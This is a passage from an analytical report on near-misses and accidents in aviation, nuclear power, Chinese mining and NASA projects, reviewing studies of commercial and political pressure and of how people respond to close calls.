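The NTSB listed an unsustainable arrival rate, rising traffic and airline scheduling among the contributing factors. Airlines bunched their flights, and managers resisted proposals to accept fewer arrivals. Controllers developed a "make it work" attitude and sent some jets to runway 33 to create more space between arrivals on the main runway.

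The government limits takeoffs and landings at the airport, but Congress had added to the traffic with laws in 2000, 2003 and 2012 that allowed roughly 50 more a day. In May 2024 it approved another ten over the objections of senators from Virginia and Maryland, who cited a near-miss between two airliners on the ground there a month earlier. Those ten flights had not started by the night of the collision, so they cannot have contributed to it.

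The earlier additions made up about 6 per cent of the airport's roughly 800 daily commercial takeoffs and landings. If these flights were spread evenly through the day, there would probably have been about 6 per cent fewer encounters with helicopters without them. The effect may have been larger at busy times, when extra arrivals strained the controllers most. But the share of northbound arrivals that controllers sent to runway 33 fell from 8.0 per cent in 2019 to 6.6 per cent in 2024, so they were not increasingly relying on it in the years before the collision.

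Demand for flights is also a weak explanation for the FAA's failure to move Route 4. Moving it need not have reduced the number of airline flights, although helicopter operators might have objected. The case for outside pressure is stronger when it comes to funding. The Defense Department required the Army to monitor flight data but, according to an Army official, declined to fund the programme. Overall, the evidence that poor practice left the hazard in place is stronger than the evidence that Congress's extra flights caused the collision.

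A better test would compare encounters per flight before and after Congress allowed more traffic. The radar counts in the NTSB's report begin in 2018, too late for a comparison around the 2012 law. The flights approved in 2024 will not allow a clean comparison either, because the FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 in March 2025, as airlines were starting those flights.

### Scoring how close an event came

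A count of near-misses gives a slight scare the same weight as an event that one switch kept from becoming a disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, started in 1979. Its analysts enter the failures from an event into a model of the plant and calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and left the reactor core damaged. An event can count as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and it is a "significant" precursor if the probability is at least 1 in 1,000.

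Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid while one of its two emergency generators is out of service. The core will suffer damage only if three more things go wrong. The other generator fails (probability 0.05), the crew cannot restore power in time (0.2), and a pump that needs no electricity also fails (0.1). If these probabilities already allow for any links between the failures, the score is:

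0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001

With one generator missing, the score is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If both generators had been available, with independent chances of failing, it would have been 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 in 20,000. The same storm is 20 times as dangerous with one generator missing, but an ordinary log would record one loss of power in either case.

Analysts can also score a weakness that no storm ever exposed. Suppose the generator is broken for 30 days, and the plant has a 3 per cent chance of losing grid power in any year. The added risk is the chance of losing power during those 30 days multiplied by the increase in the score:

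0.03 × (30 ÷ 365) × (0.001 − 0.00005) ≈ 0.0000023

At about 2.3 in a million, the broken generator just qualifies as a precursor even though nothing happened.

Similar scores could have made the danger near Reagan National easier to see. The radar data showed an average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4, or about 67 a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision, the airport could expect a collision about every 15 years. That probability is an assumption, but the FAA could have estimated the true figure from flight paths and pilots' reaction times.

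The method's models include only the failures that analysts have thought of, so they may give a low score to the kind of unforeseen combination that Perrow describes. The scores also measure how close an event came to disaster without explaining why it happened. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The commission scored this at about 6 in 1,000. Its inspector general separately found that the commission had let the plant delay an inspection largely to reduce the cost to the owner, which is evidence of commercial pressure that the score does not capture.

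### Do near-misses and accidents have the same causes?

If near-misses mostly have different causes from accidents, even a complete and well-scored archive could mislead. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested whether the causes differ in *Accident versus near miss causation* (2004). They pointed out that researchers had often confused two of Heinrich's ideas, that near-misses and accidents occur in a fixed ratio and that they have the same causes. The causes can be the same even if the ratio is not fixed. For example, fatigue might cause 30 per cent of near-misses and 30 per cent of accidents whether there are ten near-misses to each accident or a thousand.

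Wright and van der Schaaf compared the proportions of different causes in three groups of British railway incidents: those that killed or injured someone, those that only damaged equipment, and near-misses. Of 21 types of cause, only three differed significantly in frequency between the groups. The researchers took this as qualified support for the idea that near-misses and accidents have common causes, at least on the railways.

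At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one of the 21 types of cause would differ by chance alone, so three is not many. But failing to find a difference in the others does not establish that there is none, especially if some causes are rare. The result is also weak evidence about the role of pressure, which usually acts through causes such as skipped checks.

Westrum gives a reason to expect the answer to vary between organisations. He suggests that most accidents have one dominant feature, which may be rule-breaking, neglect of a known problem, overload or a hidden design flaw. Neglect may produce what he calls a "dress rehearsal", an incident that resembles the later accident. The 2013 near-miss looks like one because it occurred in the same area as the collision and also involved a military helicopter and a regional jet. A hidden design flaw may give no such warning. Westrum calls his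 scheme impressionistic, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than a finding.

Gaps in an archive can also make near-misses look different from accidents. Military aircraft made 79 per cent of the helicopter flights on the routes near Reagan National. Analysts tried to identify the aircraft that had triggered commands for airliners to climb or descend, but could do so confidently in only 123 of 366 cases. Nearly all the helicopters they identified belonged to police or medical operators. Some military helicopters did not broadcast their position, which made them harder to trace. Someone who relied on the identified cases could have concluded that Army helicopters were not part of the problem.

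Even when near-misses and accidents have the same causes, pressure can change how many near-misses become accidents. Suppose a plant loses grid power twice a year before and after a budget cut, but after the cut one of its generators is usually broken. The number of near-misses stays the same, but each one becomes 20 times as likely to damage the core, as in the earlier example.

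## Statistical studies where pressure differs between firms or over time

Inquiries and near-miss archives mostly cover organisations under some pressure, so they cannot show what would have happened with less of it. Economists have looked for similar firms that faced different levels of pressure or oversight and compared their safety records.

Comparing one firm's safety record before and after a change would often mislead. American nuclear plants must report certain safety problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, calculated that a typical reactor filed 97 per cent fewer of these reports in 2020 than in 1984. A reactor that changed owners midway through that period would look safer afterwards whatever its new owner did.

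Economists often deal with such trends with a method called *difference-in-differences*. They measure how much the record changed in the group that an event affected, then subtract the change over the same period in a group that it did not affect. Suppose utilities sell ten reactors, and unplanned shutdowns at those reactors fall from 10 a year to 6, while shutdowns at ten unsold reactors fall from 10 to 8. Subtracting the second fall from the first gives an estimated effect of 2 fewer shutdowns a year. This assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the sales. Researchers cannot observe that directly, but they can check whether the two groups were following similar trends beforehand.

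The method also works when pressure acts through organisational practice. If an owner's demands lead staff to skip checks, and the skipped checks cause shutdowns, the estimate includes those shutdowns.

### Political ties and worker deaths

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied about 275 mining, oil, metals, chemicals and construction companies listed on Chinese stock markets. They found records of 1,332 worker deaths between 2008 and 2013. They counted a firm as politically connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a government post of at least that rank.

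Connected firms had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at unconnected firms. But connected firms were also larger, had more state ownership, and were most common in construction and coal mining. After allowing for size, state ownership, industry, province and year, Fisman and Wang still found a gap of about 0.05 deaths per 1,000, which makes the death rate at connected firms about three times the rate at unconnected firms.

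A firm can also be dangerous for reasons that these statistics do not capture. Fisman and Wang therefore compared firms with themselves as connected executives arrived and left, and the death rate was again about 0.05 higher when a firm was connected. Firms whose status changed had a higher death rate than other firms even when unconnected (0.039), so their rate was slightly more than twice as high when they were connected. Fisman and Wang recorded connections at the end of the previous year, so the executive was already in place before the deaths they counted.

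The researchers suspected that connections kept inspectors away. Firms do not have to disclose safety violations, so the researchers searched newspapers for reports of major ones. Among firms that gained or lost connections, they found reports in 4.6 per cent of the years without deaths when the firm was unconnected, and in none when it was connected. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so the evidence is weak, and newspapers may have missed some inspections. In years with deaths, the rate was about 16 per cent whether or not the firm was connected. This suggests that connections deter inspectors before an accident but do not protect the firm afterwards. The same firms were also less likely to be fined for pollution when they were connected, with fines in 7 per cent of years compared with 17 per cent when they were unconnected.

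Firms choose their executives, so their political connections were not random. A company planning riskier work might hire a former mayor to deal with the consequences. Fisman and Wang reply that investors would then expect the former mayor to limit the damage from an accident. Instead, the shares of connected firms fell over 8 per cent further than those of other firms in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident. This makes it less plausible that riskier firms hired former officials for protection, but the comparison rests on only about 50 accidents at connected firms.

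Connected firms were more profitable than others, so bad management is an unlikely explanation for their higher death rates. Concealment is also unlikely to explain the gap, because connected firms could probably hide deaths more easily, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Accidents that killed at least three people are harder to conceal, and these were more than three times as common at connected firms.

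These results support the part of the pressure account that says firms use political ties to weaken oversight. They are less informative about major industrial accidents, because about half of the accidents that Fisman and Wang could date happened at construction firms, and a fall from scaffolding may have quite different causes from an explosion at a chemical plant. Fisman and Wang also had no measure of the firms' routines, so they could not test whether good practice protects workers at a politically connected firm.

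### When officials' promotions depend on safety

If political connections cause deaths by weakening inspection, giving inspectors a stronger reason to act should save the most lives at connected firms. Chinese provinces began adopting "no safety, no promotion" rules in 2005, which barred local officials from promotion unless their area met its safety target. By 2014, 20 of the 31 provinces had such rules, according to *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* (2015), NBER's summary of the study.

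In provinces that adopted a rule during the study, the death rate fell by 86 per cent at connected firms and by 30 per cent at unconnected ones. Deaths were falling across the whole sample, from 0.037 per 1,000 employees in 2008 to 0.011 in 2013, so the fall at unconnected firms may have been unrelated to the rules. The extra fall at connected firms is harder to attribute to a general trend, because it remained when Fisman and Wang controlled for anything that affected all the firms in a province in a given year.

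They explain this with a model in which inspectors weigh the trouble of inspecting a firm against the damage a death would do to their careers. Suppose a firm that neglects safety has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal accident each year, and has to comply with the rules after the first one. Over two years, the chance of an accident is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. If an accident would do 10 points of damage to the inspector's career, leaving the firm alone does 1.9 points of damage on average. Inspecting an ordinary firm might be 1 point of trouble, and inspecting one run by a former mayor might be 3. The inspector therefore has reason to visit the ordinary firm and avoid the former mayor's. If a new promotion rule raises the damage from an accident to 20 points, the average rises to 3.8, and both firms are worth a visit.

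The promotion rules also gave officials a reason to hide deaths. China's central government set each province a "death ceiling", and exceeding it would harm officials' chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling, consistent with officials adjusting their figures to stay below it. Fisman said in an interview with the American Economic Association that designers of such incentives should expect inspectors both to make workplaces safer and to manipulate the measure of their performance.

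This weakens the earlier result. If connected firms find it easier to persuade officials to leave a death out of the figures, a promotion rule could reduce reported deaths most at those firms without making them any safer. Repeating the comparison using only accidents that killed three or more people would help show how much of the fall was real.

### Who oversees the coal mines

In March 1998 China's central government handed its most important state coal mines to the provinces, and in February 2001 it took back control of safety supervision. Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, found higher death rates under provincial control and argued that it made collusion between officials and mine managers easier.

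An earlier version of their study, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011), describes how officials colluded with managers by letting them use dangerous methods in return for money or shares, and by helping to hide the results. After a flood killed 81 miners in Nandan County in 2001, local officials helped the mine's owner cover it up. It later emerged that the head of the county had received 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years.

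Jia and Nie compared death rates in 1998–2000 with those in the other years from 1995 to 2005. Rates rose under provincial control and fell once it ended, so a steady trend cannot explain the pattern. But because the reform applied to the whole country at once, other national events could have caused the rise. For example, a slump in coal prices during those three years might have led mines everywhere to spend less on safety.

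A second comparison deals with much of this problem. Each province had a vice-governor responsible for industrial safety, and Jia and Nie collected the biographies of all 71 people who held these posts. They reasoned that officials born in the province would have trusted local friends, making illegal deals easier. Under provincial control, death rates were about twice as high in provinces with a native safety official, whereas a national slump should have affected both groups.

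But birthplace is only an indirect sign of collusion. A native official might be lenient out of concern for local jobs, without taking any bribes. That would still count as political pressure as defined here, but an anti-corruption campaign would not stop it. Jia and Nie also checked whether a drive for more coal could explain the deaths, and found that death rates were, if anything, lower where output was higher. Their evidence therefore points more to weak oversight than to direct demands for higher output.

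Local officials may also respond to their rivals' safety records. *Neighborhood Effects in Bureaucracy* (Shi and Xi, 2016) found that a Chinese city tended to have more deaths in coal mine disasters when other cities in its province did, but found no such link with nearby cities across the provincial border. Officials in the same province compete for promotion, so one possible explanation is that a mayor has less reason to enforce safety when rivals have poor safety records. However, a province-wide inspection campaign would also make deaths in its cities rise and fall together.

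### Selling reactors to competitive owners

The clearest evidence on commercial pressure comes from the American nuclear industry, where utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Most of these transfers followed state laws that opened electricity generation to competition from the late 1990s. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, told the *New York Times* that a buyer might be committed to nuclear power or "only trying to make a quick buck".

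Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, used difference-in-differences to compare the transferred reactors with the rest. She published a version of the study in a journal in 2014. Her data covered 103 reactors and included three relevant kinds of event: *initiating events* (unplanned shutdowns and other unplanned changes in power), fires, and *escalated enforcement*, in which the NRC issued a formal notice of violation, a fine or an order for something more than a minor breach.

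| | Change after transfer | Change for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Escalated enforcement | −35% | −42% |

The second column adjusts for how much of the year each reactor ran. Transferred reactors ran for more of the year, so they had more time in which something could go wrong, and the improvement looks larger after Hausman's adjustment.

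The figures in the first column are imprecise. For initiating events, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 36 per cent to a rise of about 6 per cent, so Hausman could rule out a large increase in these events but could not be sure that they had fallen. The figures in the second column are more precise, especially for initiating events.

Hausman chose measures that owners would find hard to manipulate. An unplanned shutdown, for example, is hard to hide because meters record the electricity a reactor sends to the grid. She also looked at how often the NRC penalised operators for withholding information or for punishing staff who raised safety concerns. These violations were rare, and less common after a transfer, so there is no sign that the new owners were concealing problems.

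She found no significant differences in safety between the two groups in 1996–98, before any transfers. But the reactors that later changed hands had been producing less electricity, partly because of long shutdowns at a few plants. Some of these reactors might have improved under their old owners too. Utilities may also have repaired reactors to make them easier to sell.

### The dispute over Hausman's result

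Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the results for initiating events. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found much smaller and less significant effects. The effect was not significant when they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, so something unusual about those two years may explain the original result. Hausman published a two-page comment on the replication in the same volume of the journal.

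The replication makes it doubtful that the transfers improved safety, but it does not show that they made reactors more dangerous. If the true effect on initiating events is close to zero, competitive owners had about as many unplanned shutdowns as regulated ones, even though their reactors ran for more of the year. The profit motive would then not have caused a surge in this kind of near-miss. The replication does not directly challenge Hausman's results for fires and enforcement, but those events are less common, so the estimates for them were not very precise to begin with.

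Even if safety did improve, organisational practice might explain part of the improvement. A transfer changed both what the owner could earn and who managed the reactor, and Hausman could not separate the two effects. Some buyers owned many reactors and could share expertise between them. Entergy, one of the larger buyers, flew a specialist and his equipment from one reactor to another to repair a generator. Hausman also found that safety improved gradually after a transfer, which seems more consistent with new managers improving routines than with an immediate response to market prices.

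Benson's study offers some independent support. He found that transferred reactors filed about a sixth fewer safety reports than others, after adjusting for age, size and several other differences. He warns against attributing this gap to the transfers, because he designed the study to answer a question about licensing.

### Airlines and American coal mines

Competition may also harm safety by leaving firms short of money. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied large American airlines over three decades and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller ones. The pressure account predicts this if struggling airlines cut back on maintenance or training. But bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, in which case more money might not make an airline safer.

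Hausman points out that passengers can avoid an airline they think is dangerous, so an airline's safety record affects its sales, whereas electricity users cannot tell which reactor their power came from. A nuclear operator therefore has little reason to fear losing customers over a minor fire, and its incentive to prevent one comes mainly from the cost of repairs, lost output and the regulator's response.

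Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) studied the opposite pressure, in which people suddenly want more safety. They looked at American underground coal mines after a disaster elsewhere in the same state, when another accident would probably cost a mine more. In the second year after the disaster, accident rates were 18 to 80 per cent lower and productivity 11 per cent lower. They estimated that the lost productivity cost about 2.5 times as much as the safety improvement was worth.

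If this estimate is right, these mines could have been safer all along by producing less. That supports the idea that output and safety can conflict, which some managers deny. It is weaker evidence that outside pressure caused the change, because miners and managers may also have learned from the disaster itself. The researchers found some evidence that mines employed more managers afterwards, possibly because owners were worried about penalties or because they had realised they needed closer supervision.

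### Political scrutiny of nuclear plants

Politicians can also put pressure on an industry to be safer. Until the 1970s, an alliance of utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly committee of Congress promoted American nuclear power. Benson calls this alliance the "uranium triangle". Opponents of nuclear power, and politicians who supported them, then broke it up. Reviews for reactor operating licences also became much longer. They averaged about 21 months before a 1971 court ruling required the commission to assess environmental effects more fully, and about 82 months for applications made after the ruling.

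Benson compared the length of each reactor's review with the number of safety reports its operator filed between 1984 and 2020. A review that took 1 per cent longer was associated with about 0.4 per cent fewer reports. At that rate, the increase in review length from 21 to 82 months would correspond to 42 per cent fewer reports. He controlled for the reactor's age and size, its builders' experience and the politics of its state, among other things.

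He also tested five other measures of scrutiny, such as how long the earlier construction permit had taken and how many documents the state government had filed. None was clearly related to safety reports. With six measures, there was about a one in four chance that at least one would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by luck, but the result for operating licences was well beyond that threshold.

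Benson does not claim to have established cause and effect, which is harder to do. Regulators may have taken longer over plants with construction problems, which would probably make longer reviews look less useful than they were. The review may also have affected what counted as a reportable event. Operators have to report breaches of the technical limits in their licence, so if a long review led to more generous limits, the plant would file fewer reports without being any safer. Stricter limits would have the opposite effect. The number of reports also depends on whether staff notice and disclose problems. A study of French reactors, described in the next part on reporting systems, addresses this difficulty more directly.

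The documents filed by state governments are especially relevant to political pressure. More filings tended to lengthen the review, but Benson found no relationship between their number and later safety reports. He suspects that states mostly objected to a plant's location, for example because people could not evacuate the area quickly, and had little to offer on its technical design. If so, political opposition might lengthen a safety review without making it more useful.

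### Why connections and markets can have opposite effects

Politically connected Chinese firms and the competitive owners of American reactors both had strong reasons to make money. The connected firms had more deaths, but the reactors had no more shutdowns after their transfer to these owners than before, and perhaps fewer. A simple version of the pressure account, in which organisations that want more output have more accidents and near-misses, does not explain this difference. It probably depends on how much an unsafe event costs the owner.

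The owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $450,000 for each day it is shut, if electricity sells at the running cost of a fossil-fuel plant. This estimate uses the running costs Hausman cites, which are 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for fossil-fuel plants. An owner in a competitive market bears the loss from a shutdown, whereas a regulated utility could often charge its customers for the replacement electricity.

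Suppose the reactor's owner could spend $2 million repairing a pump, which would cut the chance of a ten-day shutdown from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. The shutdown would cost $4.5 million, so the repair would save $2.25 million on average and is worth doing. The owner could also spend $2 million on safer storage for used fuel. That would not prevent any shutdowns, so an owner who cared only about profit would skip it unless the regulator insisted. A captured regulator would not insist, so the owner would skip the storage but still repair the pump.

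Hausman's results therefore mostly concern the kind of safety that owners have a commercial reason to provide. She says that transfers could have increased other risks, such as those from used fuel storage and plant security. The NRC can shut down a plant that breaks its rules, which gives owners a reason to manage these risks too, but only if inspectors find and act on violations. Commercial pressure may have reduced shutdowns while making these less visible hazards worse, and her data could not show it.

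Complying with the safety rules cost the Chinese firms money every year. Construction companies, for example, had to set aside 2 per cent of their costs for safety. Neglecting safety usually had no immediate consequences if inspectors stayed away. A fatal accident hurt the firm, and connected executives often left afterwards. But in 19 of 26 cases in which a firm lost its connection in the year after a fatal accident, the executive took another senior post at a different firm. An owner might want more safety than a manager who can expect to find such a post.

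This suggests a more specific version of the pressure account. Pressure for output should increase near-misses that do not interrupt production, particularly where inspection is weak, and may reduce those that do. To test this, researchers could sort a plant's near-misses into the two kinds before looking at how each changed after a sale or a budget cut. If the two kinds rose or fell together, the cause would more likely be a general change in the quality of management.

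One defence of the simple version is that the reactor transfers do not count as commercial pressure, because pressure by definition favours output over safety and here the two did not conflict. That is reasonable as long as researchers decide which demands conflict with safety before they see which ones did harm.

None of these studies tests whether near-misses cluster before deadlines, budget votes or elections. Most of them use yearly totals, which would hide a cluster lasting a few weeks. Fisman and Wang knew the exact dates of 284 fatal accidents, but used them to study share prices. Researchers could compare those dates with political events, such as meetings at which local officials win promotion. Benson's safety reports are monthly, so researchers could also check whether reactors file more reports before state elections or in the months before regulators decide what a utility may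 charge.

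## Experiments and field studies on how people respond to near-misses

The effect of a near-miss on the people who experience it is hard to learn from company records, because firms with many near-misses usually differ from other firms in other ways. In an experiment, researchers can randomly choose who hears about an earlier near-miss and keep everything else the same, including any pressure for output. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University's business school have run many of these experiments, often with NASA staff as participants.

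### A Mars rover in a sandstorm

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional project manager. Because he is short of time, the manager skips a peer review and doesn't investigate a possible design flaw before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version of the story, the launch goes well. In another, the flaw causes trouble, but the sun happens to be in the right position for the craft to keep sending data. In the third, the sun is in the wrong position and the mission fails. Dillon and Tinsley later described the story with Peter Madsen in a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, *How to Avoid Catastrophe*.

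The manager made the same decisions in all three cases, yet participants rated him about as highly after the near-miss as after the success, and lower after the failure. If real organisations judge managers this way, a manager who skips reviews and gets lucky will keep his good reputation and will probably go on skipping them.

The second set of studies tested whether near-misses also change what people do. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive it. They could look up estimates of wheel damage, and the experimenters told the students how they would be paid. The forecast then gave a 95 per cent chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving carried about a 38 per cent risk of losing the rover.

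Some participants read an extra paragraph describing near-misses, in which the rover had already driven through sandstorms unharmed. According to the 2011 article, three-quarters of these participants chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

Dillon and Tinsley found that participants could feel safer and be more willing to take a risk while still putting it at about the same level. The rover's record would have given anyone who distrusted the official figure some reason to lower it. If the rover had survived three storms, for example, the probability of its doing so would have been about 22 per cent if each storm really had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking it, but 73 per cent if the true chance was 10 per cent.

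### Two readings of a near-miss

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, argue that people's response to a near-miss depends on how they interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take fewer precautions, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more.

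The experiments tested this with three scenarios: a household deciding whether to leave before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise during hurricane season, and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. The pattern held in all three, and among people with different amounts of real expertise.

In *Close encounters*, an article for the UN's PreventionWeb site, Dillon distinguishes between *resilient* and *vulnerable* interpretations of a near-miss. If a mudslide stops at a row of trees just above a house, the owner may conclude that the trees protect the house (resilient) or that only luck saved it (vulnerable). Details of harm encourage the vulnerable interpretation. In an experiment reported by Dillon and Tinsley in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people who heard about an earlier hurricane near-miss with no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people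 who heard either nothing or a near-miss story that included obvious harm.

Expertise in risk does not seem to prevent complacency. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near-miss.

In these experiments, Tinsley and colleagues count as near-misses only cases in which chance prevented the harm, and exclude last-minute rescues. A crew that has just put out an engine fire has better grounds for confidence than the operator of a rover that survived by chance, because the crew's training and equipment worked. The experiments therefore do not show that people are wrong to feel reassured when a planned defence succeeds.

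### Evidence that people become more careful

Liang, Rakow and colleagues found in *The day after the disaster* (2022) that near-misses made people slightly more careful. They combined seven experiments in which 841 students chose where to live in a computer-generated world. A house in the safe village earned about 10 points a round. A house in either of two risky villages earned about 15 in a round without a disaster, but had a 0.9 per cent chance of losing several hundred points. Students experienced a near-miss when they saw a disaster hit neighbouring houses but not their own.

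After a near-miss, participants tended to move slightly away from danger, and they did so much more when the disaster hit their own house. But these near-misses involved visible damage next door, so Tinsley and her co-authors would also expect them to make people more careful. The participants were students who could see the exact odds throughout, whereas plant managers seldom know theirs.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of Irish agricultural students, cites some research in which farmers became more cautious after a near-miss and other research in which they came to see serious injury as less likely. Dillon describes an earlier study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of how people responded to two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina after people there had evacuated, and Fran threatened the state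 soon afterwards. Dow and Cutter found that the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor influence on decisions about whether to evacuate for Fran.

Researchers also differ on why complacency develops. Dillon thinks people feel less threatened without changing their estimate of how likely the event is. The 2015 experiment suggested optimism as the cause, since participants were more optimistic after harmless near-misses but their general willingness to take risks did not change. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes the effect to *base-rate neglect*, in which people give too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often such cases end badly. Kirshner's four studies are useful partly because they come from outside the Georgetown group.

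The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Displaying failure rates clearly might help if people neglect base rates, but it probably won't if they know the rates and no longer feel threatened. Dillon recommends telling them what harm the near-miss could have done.

### Complacency when nobody is pushing

In the rover experiment, reading about past luck made people far more willing to drive, even though no minister or customer demanded that the rover keep moving. This supports the practice account's premise that people relax after a risk does no harm, which is a plausible first step in the normalization of deviance. It also counts against the strongest form of the pressure account, that people take more risks only when someone with power over them wants output.

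*The psychology of escalating risk* suggests that people may take bigger risks as their emotional reactions to danger fade. In its main experiment, 160 people repeatedly walked along a virtual plank that seemed to hang in mid-air. They took bigger risks over time, and those whose emotional reactions faded most increased their risks fastest. The plank was not dangerous, so becoming calmer was partly sensible. A technician who works near live equipment every day may become calmer in the same way, with much less justification.

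The students in the rover experiment did have some incentive to drive, because they had payoffs and a rover is supposed to travel. Both groups had the same incentives, so these cannot explain the gap between them. But if there had been nothing to gain from driving, even people who felt safe would have had no reason to drive. People may take risks to meet a demand for output once complacency has made them willing to.

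The size of the effect in the laboratory is also weak evidence of how many real accidents it causes. To estimate that number, researchers would need to know how often workers face such choices after a near-miss, and how often a colleague or a safety rule stops them. The participants each decided alone, whereas a launch or a reactor restart usually needs several people to agree. Dillon says that researchers still need to find out which interpretation a group adopts when its members disagree about a near-miss.

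Tinsley has written that dysfunctional leadership sometimes causes failures to learn from near-misses, but that basic psychology also contributes. The experiments support the part about psychology well.

### Which near-misses NASA recognised

Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and NASA's Edward Rogers examined whether leadership matters in a real organisation by studying reports of problems during unmanned NASA missions. In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, they found that staff reported near-misses at a higher rate when NASA had a stronger *safety climate*, meaning roughly that its leaders emphasised safety over other goals. The rate was also higher for more important projects, and the two factors together had an additional effect.

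BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) says that the records covered 1989 to 2010 and that *Columbia* launched in a period when NASA staff reported few near-misses. The data did not include *Columbia*'s flights because they carried a crew.

More reports could mean that staff noticed more near-misses or that more near-misses happened. Important missions may also have more instruments and more people watching them. The researchers therefore ran laboratory experiments, in which they could control what happened, and confirmed that safety climate and project importance each made people more likely to distinguish a near-miss from a success.

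Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, ran three studies with business students and NASA managers and contractors. Participants examined near-misses more critically after brief, subtle reminders of accountability, the project's significance or the need to avoid risk. The researchers measured how people judged an event, so it is less clear whether such reminders would stop anyone from taking a risk months later.

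The NASA findings support both the practice account and the pressure account. A safety climate is part of an organisation's culture, but leaders who emphasise efficiency may be responding to a smaller budget or a promised launch date. Researchers could test this by checking whether NASA's safety climate weakened after budget cuts, and whether reports then fell.

The findings also suggest that when leaders put less emphasis on safety, staff may mistake near-misses for successes and so be less likely to report them. A drop in reports may therefore not mean that missions have become safer.

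### Which near-misses airlines learned from

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, asked whether American airlines became safer after accidents and near-misses. Using data from 1990 to 2007, they statistically compared each airline with its own record at other times, so that lasting differences in how careful airlines were would not distort the results.

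Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) says the study covered 64 airlines. It reports that airlines paid attention to near-misses such as fires on board and ice on the wings, but neglected others, such as an aircraft rolling when it should have been stationary. According to Madsen, airlines learn from a near-miss if it belongs to a recognised category that has already caused accidents.

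An airline that has had an unusually bad year will often do better the next year by luck alone, which could look like learning. Luck does not explain why airlines also improved after accidents at other companies. But regulators sometimes order a whole industry to make changes after one crash, so some of the improvement may have come from outside pressure.

The neglected near-misses fit Turner's idea that people overlook warnings that do not match their beliefs about which hazards matter. They also fit the structural account, in which nobody can pick out the important small faults in advance. Madsen cites studies in which pilots or crew made at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 per cent of commercial flights. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have about 680 to investigate daily, nearly all of which landed safely. The airline may have to ignore most of them,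 and it would still need some way to choose which to study.

Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a risky habit that went unnoticed until an accident. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 ran off the end of a short runway at Burbank, California, went through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had made a steep, fast "slam dunk" approach, which had worked before. Past success helps to explain why pilots thought the approach was acceptable, but not why they first used it. An investigator could look for evidence of pressure by checking whether such approaches were more common on late flights.

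Georgetown University's article also reports figures from one month of ground surveillance at four airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. The last column gives the rate of these near-collisions.

| Airport | Near-collisions | Aircraft interactions | Per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
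| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most near-collisions and Memphis the fewest, but Memphis had by far the highest rate. Georgetown University says that aircraft were in near-collision conditions 31 per cent more often at Atlanta than at Minneapolis. Per interaction, the figure was about 11 per cent lower at Atlanta, but with so few events, a difference that small could easily be chance.

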